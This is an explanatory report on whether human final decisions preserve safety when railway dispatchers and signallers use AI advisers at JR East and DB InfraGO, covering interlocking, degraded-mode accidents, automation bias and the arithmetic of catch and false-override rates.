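# Human final decisions in AI-assisted railway dispatch and maintenance: does a human in the loop preserve safety?

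## Who decides what on a railway, and where a wrong decision can hurt people

Railway dispatchers decide the order and routing of trains and direct the response when a train or piece of equipment fails. Maintenance staff keep the track, signals and trains fit for that traffic. Both groups have begun to receive advice from artificial intelligence (AI) software that proposes a revised timetable after a disruption, identifies the component that has probably failed, or selects inspection images that deserve a closer look. A person then accepts or rejects the proposal, an arrangement called a "human in the loop". How much safety that person adds depends on whether they notice bad advice and on what else would stop a bad decision from affecting a moving train. Railways often have many such safeguards.

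The dispatcher decides which train goes first and which route it takes. The signaller sets the routes and gives drivers permission to move. On some railways one person does both jobs, and "controller" can mean either where the difference does not matter. *The human factor in the context of digitalised railways* (Kučera, Nachtigall and colleagues, 2026) describes line dispatchers, who manage several stations at once, replacing dispatchers who each managed one. Signalling technicians find and repair faults in the equipment, and track inspectors look for wear and damage in the rails and the parts that hold them in place.

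### From a red signal back to normal running

A signal at a junction can stay red although the line beyond it is empty, and the signal itself may be working properly. Network Rail's *Signals explained* (2018), written for British passengers, says that a "signal failure" usually means the wider signalling system has lost some information it needs, such as the exact position of a train. The cause may be in the power supply, the equipment that detects trains, one of many thousands of small components, or the points (the movable rails that steer a train from one track to another).

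When a signal fails, the signaller is often the first to know, because the signal will not clear for the next train. In Britain, the Rail Safety and Standards Board (RSSB) publishes the rules for what happens next. RSSB's *Failure of, or work on, signalling equipment* (2024) makes the signaller "responsible for the safe working of trains" during the failure. It requires them to make the line safe, tell neighbouring signallers and the Operations Control office, and write the details in a register. The edition in force since December 2025, RSSB's *Failure of, or work on, signalling equipment* (2025), changed only the part on the signaller's general responsibilities. The division of labour is much the same in New South Wales, where the RailSafe rules require the signaller to set a suspect signal to stop, warn drivers about affected automatic signals, and call both the network controller and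 a maintenance representative.

The signaller also makes the first attempt at fault diagnosis, which means working out which component has failed and what will restore it. A signal that appears to have failed on the signaller's screen may be working normally beside the track, with only the screen indication wrong. British rules let the signaller assume this and run trains normally if the signal passes every check on a list, or if a technician confirms that only the indications are wrong. Among other things, the signal must show the correct colour when cleared and return to red behind a train, and there must be no sign that the electronic link to the site has failed. The signal in this example fails the checks because it will not clear.

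So a technician has to go and look. Before any repair starts, the technician and signaller agree on what has failed, what other equipment the repair will affect, whether to disconnect anything, and when work can begin. A technician who is stuck can call on more senior staff. Network Rail (2024) grades technical staff by level in a signal maintenance handbook, and the upper levels include people who regularly advise on failures or endorse what others propose to do.

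While trains queue, the dispatcher needs a recovery plan: a revised order, route or timetable. *Human-AI Interaction in Safety-Critical Network Infrastructures*, a paper by Mussi, Metelli and colleagues, including co-authors from Swiss Federal Railways and Deutsche Bahn, describes the options as changes to a train's speed, path or platform. The dispatcher may have only minutes to choose after an accident or technical failure, while smaller adjustments can sometimes wait a few hours. On a busy network, a local choice can delay trains far down the line, which is one reason controllers do not always make the final decision in a disruption. The Skills England job description gives them complete autonomy over their own area in normal running, but they refer some decisions to a manager or technical expert when the needs of the whole network must be considered.

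Even with a recovery plan, the signaller must give each driver permission to move, and with the signal stuck at red this means telling the driver to pass it. If all the train detection on the route shows clear, RSSB's rules allow this on three conditions. The previous train must have passed the next stop signal and the safety margin beyond it, no conflicting train may have permission to move, and the signaller must have told the driver that the detection equipment is working and shows a clear line. The signaller can authorise each train this way until the technician reports that the equipment is working again. The signaller then records the report, tells Operations Control, and goes back to using the signal, while the dispatcher clears the remaining delay from the timetable.

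### What the equipment prevents

In normal running, two layers of protection limit the harm a controller's mistake can cause. The older one is the interlocking, safety equipment that prevents any combination of points and signals that would put trains in conflict. If a dispatcher's plan brings two trains to the same junction at once, the signaller can set a route for only one of them. The interlocking locks the points under that route and keeps the conflicting signals red, so the other train waits. When a set of points fails, the last signal before them also turns red automatically, according to Network Rail's *Signals and points failure*.

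An interlocking cannot stop a driver who runs past a red signal. Automatic train protection does this by braking a train that exceeds its permitted speed or passes the point to which it may run, but it depends on correct data. The Office of Rail and Road (ORR), Britain's rail regulator, explains in *Command, Control and Signalling* (2025) that the on-board computer needs the train's weight, length and braking capability. If someone understates the braking capability, the train slows too early and wastes capacity, but if they overstate it, the equipment can no longer supervise speed and stopping point safely. ORR regards this as a particular concern for freight trains, whose make-up changes from trip to trip.

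Most British main lines have a simpler device, the Train Protection and Warning System, which covers the higher-risk signals and some speed restrictions. ORR estimates that it cuts the main-line risk from trains passing red signals by about 85%, and reports no main-line deaths from that cause since the 1999 regulations requiring it came into force. The system was a stopgap, and ORR says the industry expected to replace it by 2009.

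### Delay risk and safety risk

With this protection working, a poor recovery plan usually just makes passengers late, as when the dispatcher lets a slow freight train out ahead of an express or sends three trains towards a station with two free platforms. This is delay risk, whereas safety risk is the chance that a decision injures or kills someone. The same decision can carry either risk, depending on the state of the equipment at the time. Sending a train through a set of points risks delay while the interlocking can confirm that the points are locked. If it cannot, and a signaller tells the driver to pass the red signal anyway, the train could derail.

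Degraded mode means running trains under special rules after protective equipment has failed. Railways use it because stopping all trains, the safe response to a failure, strands passengers and disrupts the timetable. *Command, control and signalling*, current guidance from the regulator ORR, describes these procedures as inherently vulnerable, with "few engineering controls to rely on", and dependent on people following the process and communicating well.

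Early on 22 October 2020, a signaller at Bognor Regis, on the English south coast, could not clear the signal for a departing passenger train. A battery that powered the points had failed, the points had stopped partway, and the interlocking was correctly holding the signal at red. The signaller did not know this. He had checked his levers against an informal crib sheet and found them in the correct positions, but the lever for motor-driven points shows only the position the signaller has requested. The indicator lights above the levers, which show the points' actual position, were probably blank. He gave the driver permission to pass the signal, and the train's leading wheels dropped between the rails at about 5 mph. None of the roughly 14 people on board was hurt. The Rail Accident Investigation Branch (RAIB), which examines British rail accidents, concluded in *Passenger train derailment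 at Bognor Regis station, West Sussex, 22 October 2020* (2020) that signallers in degraded operation may not be able to rely on the interlocking and need to use all the information they have.

The same case shows that delay risk and safety risk are connected. The signaller had just authorised another train to pass two red signals, the departure was running late, and he was conscious of the growing delay. RAIB thought that time pressure and probable fatigue helped explain why he missed the blank lights. Even a recovery plan that only causes delay can leave a signaller less time for safety decisions.

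More people checking does not necessarily help either. At Denbigh Hall South Junction, on the main line north-west of London, a train had to make an unusual wrong-direction move because of a fault at one end. Signallers proposed and set up a route without realising that it was invalid, later checks did not catch the mistake, and the train derailed, according to Railfanning's *RAIB: Wrong-Route Move Led to West Coast Main Line Derailment*. RAIB's *Derailment at Denbigh Hall South Junction* (2026) recommends, among other things, training signallers in how to check a proposed path. At higher speeds, a mistake is less likely to end without harm. González (2026) reported in *Double failure revealed in Toledo train disaster* that before the 2026 collision at Urda in Spain, a high-speed train had permission to proceed after its LZB protection system failed.

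Some decisions have little technical protection even when all the equipment is working. When a farmer phones to ask if it is safe to drive a tractor over a private crossing, or a track gang asks for a line to be closed to trains, the answer depends on what the signaller knows and notices. RAIB's *Class investigation into human performance in signalling operations* (2020) examined several groups of such incidents, and RAIB's chief inspector called the signaller's decision "often the last line of defence against tragedy". At Hockham Road in 2016, a shift supervisor failed to see that a train was approaching and let a tractor and trailer cross, and a collision followed. ORR's 2025 text attributes this partly to the control centre's layout, which had four workstations instead of the six designers had recommended and gave staff an inadequate overview of the area.

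### When someone judges a defect harmless

Fault diagnosis can hurt people when someone decides that unsafe equipment is fine, or mistakes a correct warning for a fault. Other errors are usually less serious. A wrong guess about a dead signal, for example, usually means a longer wait for the right spare part. RailStaff's *Taking pride in our work* (2026) describes a signaller who tried to raise the barriers at a level crossing after two passenger trains had gone by. The system was working correctly and kept the barriers down because a freight train was coming. The barriers had failed not long before, so the signaller assumed they had failed again and used an emergency release to override the system. The paper seal meant to discourage use of the release had been broken for four months, and the signaller had been using it routinely.

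In other cases the protective equipment cannot detect the defect. RAIB's *Derailment at Hopetown Junction, Darlington, 31 January 2026* (2026) describes the derailment of a passenger train, and its lessons concern rails that spread apart under load. The signs are loose screws and decaying sleepers. An interlocking checks points and signals, and automatic train protection checks speed and position, so neither will stop a train because of a loose screw. If an inspector sees one and lets it pass, there may be no further check before a train arrives.

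Repairs can also introduce faults into the signalling that protects trains. In an incident RAIB examined, maintenance staff had disconnected a signal overnight and apparently put it back into service with a fault that made it wrongly show red and yellow. A driver passed it at about 20 mph, saw the tail lights of a stationary train, and stopped about 75 metres short of it. Engineers call a fault that leaves equipment in a dangerous state a wrong-side failure. European rules also rely on people to judge whether a fault is dangerous. When a driver's display reports a trackside malfunction, the driver tells the signaller, and under *Degraded situations (DEG)*, a manual from the EU's railway agency (ERA), the company that runs the track must determine whether the failure affects safe operation.

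### Where AI advice comes in

AI advises railway staff at several points, and the risk differs between them. The most familiar is advice on recovery plans. ORR describes traffic management software that finds coming conflicts between trains and offers plans to avoid them, and JR East in Japan and DB InfraGO in Germany are among the railways that now have AI advisers. While the interlocking works, bad advice on recovery plans mostly risks delay. The risk from advice on fault diagnosis is harder to classify, because a suggestion to replace the wrong relay wastes an hour, but a mistaken suggestion that only the screen indication has failed may lead staff to return trains to normal speed over a real defect.

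Software also screens inspection data, sorting images or sensor readings and passing the suspicious ones to a person. This can make the railway safer. ORR points out that remote monitoring lets staff fix equipment before it fails, and each failure prevented avoids a period of running in degraded mode. But the person sees only what the software passes on, so they can reject a false alarm but cannot catch a cracked rail that the software classified as sound, unless the railway also has people check a sample of what was filtered out.

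A person's control over an AI system depends on how they are involved. With sign-off, the person must approve each AI proposal before it takes effect. With a veto, the proposal goes ahead unless they object in time. With monitoring, the person only watches a system that acts by itself. Suppose the controller is on the telephone about a level crossing when the AI produces a new plan that holds a freight train outside a junction. With sign-off, the old plan stays in force until the call ends. With a veto, the new plan starts when the time for objecting runs out. With monitoring, the train has already stopped by the time the controller looks up.

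Mussi and colleagues report that railways are exploring both ends of this range. At one end, software detects problems, decides and acts, while supervisors review its performance and adjust settings such as the length of delay that triggers it to act. At the other, people and software propose solutions to each other, and the person can reject a plan because of something the software has no data on. Sign-off gives the firmest guarantee that a person takes part in each decision, but a hurried controller can approve a plan without examining it.

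One of the main ways a person's check of automated advice can fail is what researchers call automation bias, which means following the advice instead of checking other available information. For example, a signaller might read "indication fault only" on a diagnostic screen and let trains run without first making sure that the signal goes back to red behind each one.

Complacency means monitoring automation too little because it has usually worked. A controller whose route-setting software has worked correctly all winter may stop watching it closely and fail to notice when it routes a long train to a short platform.

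Deskilling means losing a skill, or never gaining it, because a machine does the task. A technician who joined the railway after it adopted diagnostic software may never have traced a points fault with a meter and a wiring diagram, and so will have little basis for questioning the software when it names the wrong component.

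## What railways report about AI advisers already in use

JR East, which runs the Yamanote line and many other commuter lines around Tokyo, uses AI to help diagnose failed signalling equipment. DB InfraGO, which manages Germany's rail infrastructure, uses it to propose recovery plans. Both companies leave the final decision to a person and have published a good deal about that person's role. Nearly all the public information comes from the operators or from Hitachi, JR East's partner on its first system. Their press releases and conference slides are good evidence of how the companies want staff to use AI advice, but much weaker evidence of how staff use it when things go wrong.

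### Diagnosing signal faults in Tokyo

When signalling equipment fails on JR East, a dispatcher in the control room directs the technicians at the site. According to JR East's *信号設備におけるAIを活用した輸送安定性向上に向けた取り組み* (2022), technicians traditionally find the cause by elimination, following a manual to check one device after another, and some faults require measurements at many places before trains can run again.

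In March 2023, JR East introduced an AI system for part of the signalling equipment around Tokyo. It helps dispatchers decide where to look first when the equipment fails. The Japanese transport ministry (MLIT) gave the system a prize, and MLIT's *鉄道信号システム故障時のAIによる復旧支援システム* describes how it works. The software was trained on 17 years of faults in track circuits, the electrical devices that detect whether a train is on a section of line. Dispatchers type a running log of each failure, which they already had to do during repairs, so the system gives them no extra work. The software compares the log with records of earlier failures and retrieves the 100 most similar cases. It highlights keywords so that the dispatcher does not overlook them, and shows the causes and remedies that fit best. The ministry's diagram labels the software "AI chief dispatcher", although it only advises dispatchers.

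JR East illustrated the display with a made-up signal fault. A technician measures 0.3 volts and no current at a transformer, then 0.2 volts and 1 amp at the rails. The software lists three past faults, each with the repair that worked: a broken transformer in 2009, a piece of metal touching the rail in 2015, and a short-circuited cable in 2020. These faults had different causes, so the dispatcher has to choose between them, and can read each case to see how well it fits.

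According to Hitachi's *JR東日本と、AIを活用した鉄道設備の復旧対応支援システムを実用化* (2022), the software also accounts for a fault's rarity when it scores similarity, so it can find cases that people would not think to compare. Even veteran dispatchers get little practice with rare faults. AI advice may be most useful for these faults, but dispatchers also have the least experience with which to judge it.

In November 2022 JR East reported that the system had cut one simulated recovery from about two hours to about one, and that it expected savings of around 50%. Twenty days later Hitachi presented the same figures as a result "confirmed" in a trial that had begun in March 2020 and covered only track circuits. Hitachi also said dispatchers rated the suggestions highly, but gave no numbers. Neither company reported how many faults the test included, how often the AI's leading suggestion was correct, or how much time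 a wrong suggestion wasted. A wrong suggestion can send technicians to the wrong equipment first, so the average saving depends on how often that happens.

### When the AI also reads the manual

In June 2025 JR East announced a version that uses generative AI. The company planned to introduce it on its high-speed lines and on conventional lines around Tokyo between October 2025 and March 2026 (*信号通信設備に「鉄道版生成AI」を活用し輸送のさらなる安定性向上を実現します*, 2025). The AI writes the log from radio calls with the technicians, so the dispatcher no longer types it. It analyses equipment manuals as well as past cases, and staff can add new material every day instead of waiting for the manufacturer. The dispatcher gets a probable cause, a course of action and an estimated time of recovery instead of graphs and precedents.

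In the release's worked example, a signal fails at 08:30, and a technician arrives at 09:00 and measures 10 volts and 1 amp at a transformer at 09:10. The AI's first candidate cause is a cable with faulty insulation. It writes the next steps as log entries for events that have not happened yet, in which the technician measures the cable's resistance at 09:30 and finds a short circuit at 09:45. The AI advises switching to a spare circuit and estimates recovery at 10:50.

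The resistance measurement tests the AI's diagnosis. If the reading is normal, the cable is probably sound, and the technicians have lost half an hour but not repaired the wrong thing. This check depends on the equipment and the technician, so it works even if the dispatcher has simply accepted the AI's answer.

The dispatcher's own check has changed more. JR East's diagrams of the 2023 system and the generative version each show four steps, and both end with the dispatcher's instruction to the technicians. In the 2023 diagram, the dispatcher compares the AI's result with manuals and other material before giving the instruction. In the generative version's diagram, the AI uses the manuals in its analysis, and the dispatcher bases the instruction on the result.

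Presumably the dispatcher can still open a manual, but the procedure in the diagram no longer includes that step. Suppose the AI uses the manual for a different model of transformer, so it mistakes a faulty reading of 10 volts for a normal one and concludes that the cable is at fault. A dispatcher following the 2023 procedure would look up the reading and could spot the mistake, whereas under the new procedure the dispatcher receives an answer that appears to agree with the manual.

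The automatic log has a similar effect. A dispatcher who types "10 volts" has at least taken in the figure. If the AI transcribes the wrong voltage from a radio call, the error enters both the diagnosis and the log that the dispatcher would use to check the diagnosis. But the dispatcher also heard the call, and may listen better without having to type.

Before the generative version went into service, JR East forecast that it would halve recovery time in complex cases, where the cause is hard to find. The figure is the same as in 2022, although by June 2025 the company had two years of real faults from which it could have measured the time saved by the earlier system. JR East did not specify whether the new saving is relative to working without AI or with the 2023 system.

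The company also expects inexperienced staff to be able to carry out the same recovery process as expert colleagues, and presents this as a way to stop depending on individual knowledge. This is attractive to a railway that expects to have fewer staff, but dispatchers who lose their skills would be less able to question the AI.

JR East appears to have published no measured result since. In its report on digital projects in 2025, the company still expects a saving of up to about 50% (JR East, 2025). JR East and JR West's *共創で進化する鉄道電気分野の「設備のスマートメンテナンス」や「工事業務の機械化・DX」* (2026) lists sharing the generative system between the two companies as work in progress and gives no performance figures. JR East's *輸送障害発生時の設備点検にAIによる画像解析とドローンを導入します* (2026) gives a newer figure, resuming service about 30% sooner with the help of cameras and drones, but this is also a target.

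In its digital report, JR East lists excessive dependence among the risks of generative AI, and having staff make the final decision among the countermeasures. It also promises "human-in-the-loop mechanisms" in the group's AI policy, JR East (2026). But a dispatcher can make the final decision and still depend too much on the AI, and neither document includes a way to find out whether the countermeasure works.

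### An AI agent for alarm floods

JR East and Hitachi are also testing AI on ATOS, the system that manages traffic on conventional lines around Tokyo. ATOS connects many devices, and when one fails, the devices linked to it raise alarms too. The alarms all reach the dispatcher's screen at once, along with reports from staff at the site, according to Hitachi's *日立、JR東日本における輸送の安定性向上に向け、鉄道運行管理システムにて初めてAIエージェントを活用する共同検証に合意* (2025). The dispatcher has to work out which device failed first, usually by searching very long manuals. If they don't help, the dispatcher calls specialists or the manufacturer's engineers, which takes more time.

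For the trial, due to start around September 2025, Hitachi planned to build a large language model from JR East's system specifications, its own equipment documents and the practical knowledge of both companies. An AI agent would use this model and follow fault-handling scenarios that imitate how experts think, then suggest where the fault is and what to do about it.

The companies set out to measure whether the agent saves dispatchers time and effort. A dispatcher may save time by finding the cause faster or by checking less, and measuring time alone does not show which. The companies could find out by including some faults for which the agent gives a wrong answer and counting how often dispatchers notice, but they have not announced such a test.

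Hitachi published two undated articles about the trial while it was still running, and neither gives results. *鉄道の安全をAIエンジニアリングで次のステージへ(前編)* reports that developers are still adapting the agent for real operations. *鉄道の安定運行を支えるAIの進化の鍵、エスノグラファー(後編)* describes ethnographers going into the workplace to uncover hidden know-how. If they succeed, the agent will draw on more of what experienced dispatchers know, but newer dispatchers will not necessarily learn it.

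### How ADA-PMB works out a recovery plan

DB InfraGO's adviser, ADA-PMB, recommends the order and routing of trains. Zieger and Richta (2025), who work for the company, describe the program in *DB InfraGO’s Automated Dispatching Assistant ADA-PMB*. It starts with a snapshot of the timetable, the trains' positions, closed tracks and the routes already set. It identifies trains that will need the same section of track at the same time, trains that are off schedule, and trains whose planned path is closed. It then works out the possible routes and speeds for each train and searches for the combination that causes the least total delay at customers' stops, taking train priority into account.

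The search can take up to 60 seconds. Finding the best plan could take much longer, so the software keeps track of how far from the best its current plan could be. ADA-PMB uses a plan only if that gap is 10% or less. For example, if a plan involves 100 minutes of total delay, the software must have proved that no plan could bring the total below 90. The program then checks the plan against any changes on the line in the meantime and turns it into recommendations, such as letting a fast train overtake at the next station. A plan for the next 20 minutes is often enough, because so much can change after that.

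DB's earlier program resolved conflicts between two trains at a time, using rules agreed with operating staff. *Automatische Dispositionsunterstützung mit ADA-PMB* (Richta, Rittner and Große, 2022) reports that the program proved useful in a field test in 2011 and 2012, but DB never adopted it for dispatching. Fixing one conflict can create another further down the line, and ADA-PMB avoids this by considering all the trains in its area together. The computing time this takes limits the size of the area, so DB InfraGO divides the network into sections and passes results from one to the next. It can take several runs to reach a stable plan across neighbouring sections.

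Machine learning plays only a small part. It suggests likely speeds for some trains, which gives the search a head start and makes it up to about 10% more efficient, according to conference slides by Hannah Richta, who leads the team behind the program (Richta (2025)). DB InfraGO must treat all train companies equally and be able to justify its choices, and its staff considered machine learning too opaque to make the decision itself. Deutsche Bahn's train companies have a different tool, KI Dispo, which uses learning algorithms to propose ways to keep passengers punctual. The dispatcher keeps "full authority to act" with that tool too, according to Deutsche Bahn's *KI in der Disposition für eine modernere Bahn* (2024).

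Bad advice from ADA-PMB is therefore more likely to come from missing or wrong information than from a failure in the search. For example, the program does not check whether two services need the same train or crew, partly because it lacks the data. So it could recommend holding a train at a junction even though its driver has to take another train out ten minutes later. A dispatcher who knows this has a good reason to reject the recommendation.

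### From the recommendation to the signal

ADA-PMB began in 2020 on part of the Berlin S-Bahn, the city's suburban railway, where conditions were fairly simple because all the trains run at similar speeds. In November 2022 DB tried it between Frankfurt and Hanau, where long-distance, regional and freight trains share the tracks, and later extended it to an approach to Frankfurt with more than 2,200 train runs a day. The Berlin pilot has since ended. By November 2025 the program was active around Frankfurt, between Munich and Lindau, between Stuttgart and Plochingen, and in North Rhine-Westphalia, according to Railway Gazette International's *DB InfraGO embraces artifical intelligence to support train dispatchers* (2025).

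New recommendations arrive every minute. In the Berlin pilot, the dispatcher saw them as tiles in a separate window, with the most urgent at the top. Each tile showed the location, the trains, the proposed action and the time left to arrange it with the signaller. The dispatcher could choose to send the developers anonymous feedback by pressing a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button.

To act on a recommendation, the dispatcher first has to find the trains and the location on the main control screen. If the advice looks sensible, the dispatcher phones the signaller, who carries it out. Zieger and Richta call this arrangement unsatisfactory and acknowledge that it leaves recommendations unused, especially when stress is high and there are many conflicts at once. DB InfraGO wanted the assistant for those situations.

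DB InfraGO planned to move the recommendations onto the main screen by December 2026 and to replace the phone calls with digital messages by the end of 2027. The dispatcher will then accept or reject each recommendation with a click. An accepted recommendation will go straight to the signaller, who can also accept or reject it, and the two will need to talk only if they disagree. The new design should help staff use more of the good advice, but it also removes much of the work of finding the trains on the main screen and explaining the plan to a colleague, during which a dispatcher might notice that something is wrong.

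On parts of the line between Munich and Lindau, the signaller is also the dispatcher and has received ADA-PMB's recommendations directly since 2025. Richta told Railway Gazette International that the signaller there decides on the recommendation, makes the safety check and authorises the train. Nobody else looks at the plan before the train moves, whereas a separate signaller might catch a mistake that the dispatcher overlooked.

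The interlocking prevents many of the worst errors, but not every unsafe movement, even in normal running. Richta also told the magazine that hard-wired protocols ensure that dispatchers and signallers can never authorise an unsafe movement, which is too strong. Before a train gets permission to proceed, the signaller has to check by hand that it may use the infrastructure. Digitale Schiene Deutschland (2025), the German programme for digital rail technology, describes this check as relevant to safety and not fully covered by the control systems. ADA-PMB can recommend moving a train to another track, which may leave the signaller to make this check under time pressure.

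### What the Frankfurt figures measure

DB InfraGO has published one measurement of how often trains run as ADA-PMB recommends. Staff who manage bottlenecks around Frankfurt examined its recommendations on the order in which trains should merge onto a line. Richta reports that trains ran in the recommended order 7,183 times (about 70%) and in a different order 3,048 times. Trains that ran in the recommended order gained an average of about 100 seconds relative to the timetable, compared with those that did not. The effect varied widely between locations, and was largest at Hanau West and weak at Frankfurt's main station, where many trains start or finish their journeys.

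The 70% figure measures how often trains ran as advised, which can differ from what dispatchers decided. If ADA-PMB advised sending an express first and the dispatcher did so without looking at its window, the case counts as following the advice. If a dispatcher agreed with the advice but could not reach the signaller in time, the case counts as not following it. The 3,048 cases probably include deliberate rejections, advice that nobody read and advice that came too late, but DB InfraGO has not published how many there were of each.

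Traffic conditions may also account for some of the 100 seconds. Recommendations are more likely to go unused when many trains are in conflict, and trains probably lose more time in those situations regardless of the order they run in. The published material does not indicate whether the estimate allows for this. A fairer test would be to show dispatchers the advice on randomly chosen days, hide it on the others, and compare the delays.

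The follow rate also doesn't measure how well dispatchers catch errors. Suppose 200 of the 10,231 recommendations were bad. The follow rate would be about 70% whether dispatchers rejected all 200 or all 200 were among the 7,183 that trains followed.

### What neither operator appears to publish

Neither company appears to publish the share of recommendations that a person read and approved. DB InfraGO's 70% is the closest figure. The thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons could have provided another, but pressing them was voluntary, and DB has released quotations and general descriptions of positive feedback instead of totals. JR East has not reported how often its dispatchers follow the AI's diagnosis.

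Neither system has a published catch rate, either. JR East could probably calculate one from its records, because technicians usually learn the real cause of a fault when they repair it. The company could count the cases in which the AI's first candidate was wrong and check how often the dispatcher questioned it before technicians acted on it. This would be harder for DB InfraGO, since a recovery plan is rarely just right or wrong. Someone would have to reconstruct the traffic and work out what would have happened under a different plan.

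False overrides, where a person rejects advice that was right, are equally hard to find in the published figures. If the 100 seconds is a real effect, some of the 3,048 decisions in Frankfurt that went against the recommended order probably caused avoidable delay. Others may have been good decisions by dispatchers who knew something the program did not, and an average over all of them does not show which were which.

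Neither operator publishes how long staff spend on each decision. ADA-PMB's tiles showed how long the dispatcher had left to act, but not how long the dispatcher took. Decision times would help to show whether staff are checking the advice. A dispatcher who regularly takes less than two seconds to approve a change involving four trains is unlikely to have looked at where all four are. The planned accept and reject buttons would make it easy to record the time of each decision.

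The public evidence does not include these figures, but the companies may well have some of them already. DB InfraGO has an internal dashboard that continuously tracks ADA-PMB, and JR East's system logs every fault it handles. The companies may also have ordinary reasons not to publish the figures, such as agreements with staff about monitoring individual performance.

The operators' accounts are most convincing where they are unflattering to their own product. DB InfraGO had little to gain from admitting that busy dispatchers leave advice unused, and JR East's own diagrams show that the dispatcher's comparison with the manuals has been removed. Statements that staff welcome the system or that a person always decides deserve less weight, since nearly any company introducing such a tool would make them. Germany's Federal Network Agency is legally responsible for checking that ADA-PMB treats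 all train companies neutrally, according to Trackopedia's *DB InfraGO deploys AI-based scheduling assistant ADA-PMB*, so outside scrutiny is possible. However, no outside body appears to have published a similar check on how often dispatchers catch the program's mistakes.

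## The arithmetic of a second check

A dispatcher who checks every AI diagnosis will reject some that are wrong, but also some that are right, which can add errors. Whether the railway ends up with fewer errors depends on three rates.

Let p be the AI's error rate. The catch rate, c, is the share of wrong proposals that the person notices and rejects, and the false-override rate, f, is the share of right proposals that the person rejects. In the simplest case, every catch leads to the right answer and every false override leads to a wrong one. The share of decisions that end up wrong is then:

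p(1 − c) + (1 − p)f

The first part counts the AI errors that the person missed, and the second counts the errors that the person introduced.

Suppose an AI makes 1,000 fault diagnoses with p = 5%, c = 60% and f = 3%. Of the 50 wrong diagnoses, the dispatcher catches 30 and misses 20. Of the 950 correct ones, the dispatcher rejects an average of 28.5. That makes 48.5 errors, compared with 50 if the railway had always followed the AI, so the 1,000 reviews prevent a net 1.5 errors.

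Raising the catch rate to 80% would reduce the total to 38.5. Cutting false overrides from 3% to 1% would do more, reducing it to 29.5, while an increase to 5% would raise it to 67.5. False overrides have such a large effect because right diagnoses outnumber wrong ones 19 to 1.

The check leaves the number of errors unchanged when catches equal false overrides, and reduces it when pc > (1 − p)f. With p = 5% and c = 60%, f has to stay below about 3.2%. This means that more than half of the person's rejections must be correct, and in the example 30 out of 58.5 (51%) are. A railway could measure this share by following up only the rejected proposals, without finding the wrong ones that staff accepted.

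As the AI improves, the check becomes harder to justify by the total number of errors. If the AI is wrong in only 1% of 1,000 diagnoses, the same dispatcher catches 6 of its 10 errors but rejects about 30 right diagnoses. That leaves about 34 errors, compared with 10 if the dispatcher had always followed the AI.

Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) found something like this in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*. They asked 48 physicians and final-year medical students to classify heart sound recordings as normal or abnormal with an AI's advice. While the AI was right 90% of the time, the participants were right only 81% of the time. With only two possible answers, rejecting wrong advice always gave the right one, so the formula applies exactly. Even if the participants caught none of the AI's errors, they must have rejected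 at least 9.5% of its correct advice.

A catch rate of 60% may also be too high. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) describes an experiment by Biro and colleagues in which physicians reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients caught between a quarter and a third of the planted errors. At a catch rate of 30%, the dispatcher in the example could reject only about 1.6% of right diagnoses before the check did more harm than good.

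### Weighing errors by harm

An error count gives a wasted hour the same weight as a derailment. If p is the probability that the AI is wrong, c the probability that the human catches its error, and f the probability that the human overrides a correct decision, then the check reduces total harm when pcM > (1 − p)fN, where M is the harm from a missed AI error and N is the harm from a false override.

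Suppose an AI sometimes mistakes a faulty signal for a faulty screen indication. A signaller who accepts the mistake may let trains run past the defect at normal speed, while one who rejects a correct report sends a technician on an unnecessary trip. If a missed error counts as 10 units of harm and an unnecessary trip as 1, the check in the original example reduces the harm from 500 units to 228.5, even though it barely reduces the number of errors.

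A human check can also increase harm. Suppose the AI warns that a train is approaching a level crossing, and its errors are false warnings that only cause delay. The dangerous mistake is then to reject a correct warning, as happened when the signaller assumed that working barriers had failed and used the emergency release. With the weights reversed, following every warning causes 50 units of harm, and checking them causes 305. A railway that requires the same sign-off for both kinds of advice would reduce harm in one case and increase it in the other.

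Nobody can set these weights precisely, but a railway can work out how large they must be to justify the check. With the AI that is wrong 1% of the time, a missed error must do more than about five times as much harm as a false override.

### Telling good advice from bad, and being ready to object

The catch rate and the false-override rate usually rise and fall together, because someone who objects more often rejects more of the AI's correct outputs as well as more of its wrong ones. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies signal detection theory, a method psychologists use to study decisions under uncertainty, to people who oversee AI. The paper distinguishes sensitivity, which is how well someone can detect errors, from response bias, which is their tendency to report an error given the evidence they perceive.

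In the standard version, each proposal gives the person some amount of evidence that it is wrong. The amounts follow one bell curve for right proposals and another, further along the scale, for wrong ones. The person objects when the evidence passes a threshold. The distance between the two curves measures sensitivity:

d′ = z(c) − z(f)

Here z converts a rate into a position on a standard bell curve. For the dispatcher in the example, d′ is 0.25 + 1.88, or about 2.13. The results below are for the same ability with only the threshold changed, again for 1,000 diagnoses of which 50 are wrong.

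| Readiness to object | False-override rate | Catch rate | Missed errors | New errors | Total errors | Harm if a missed error counts 10 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reluctant | 1% | 42% | 28.8 | 9.5 | 38.3 | 297.6 |
| As in the example | 3% | 60% | 20.0 | 28.5 | 48.5 | 228.5 |
| Ready | 10% | 80% | 9.8 | 95.0 | 104.8 | 193.5 |

The dispatcher who is reluctant to object makes the fewest errors, but the one who objects readily does the least harm. All three have the same sensitivity, meaning they are equally good at telling right advice from wrong. Telling staff to be more sceptical makes them object more readily, like the dispatchers lower in the table, which helps only if missed errors are much worse than false overrides. To reduce both missed errors and false overrides, the railway has to raise sensitivity, for example by giving the dispatcher an independent measurement to compare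 with the AI's answer.

AI advice can change a person's threshold. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, had 290 people judge whether a set of 16 words contained a particular theme. Some worked alone, and others received recommendations from an AI that was right 70% of the time. The recommendations had no significant effect on sensitivity or overall accuracy, but people who received them needed less evidence before saying that the theme was there. Participants who knew more about this kind of task had better sensitivity, but their thresholds were no different. The participants were members of the public solving word puzzles, so the size of the effect may be different for controllers. But the experiment shows that a railway could measure the same accuracy before and after introducing AI advice and miss a change in the kind of mistakes its staff make.

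Time pressure can affect both parts. A hurried dispatcher sees less of the evidence, which lowers sensitivity. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) models checking as a search in which the chance of finding an error within V minutes is 1 − e^(−V/κ), where κ is the average time to find one. If κ is five minutes, a two-minute check finds 33% of errors and a ten-minute check finds 86%. If the false-override rate stayed at 3%, the dispatcher in the original example would have to catch at least 57% of errors to break even, which would take just over four minutes per diagnosis.

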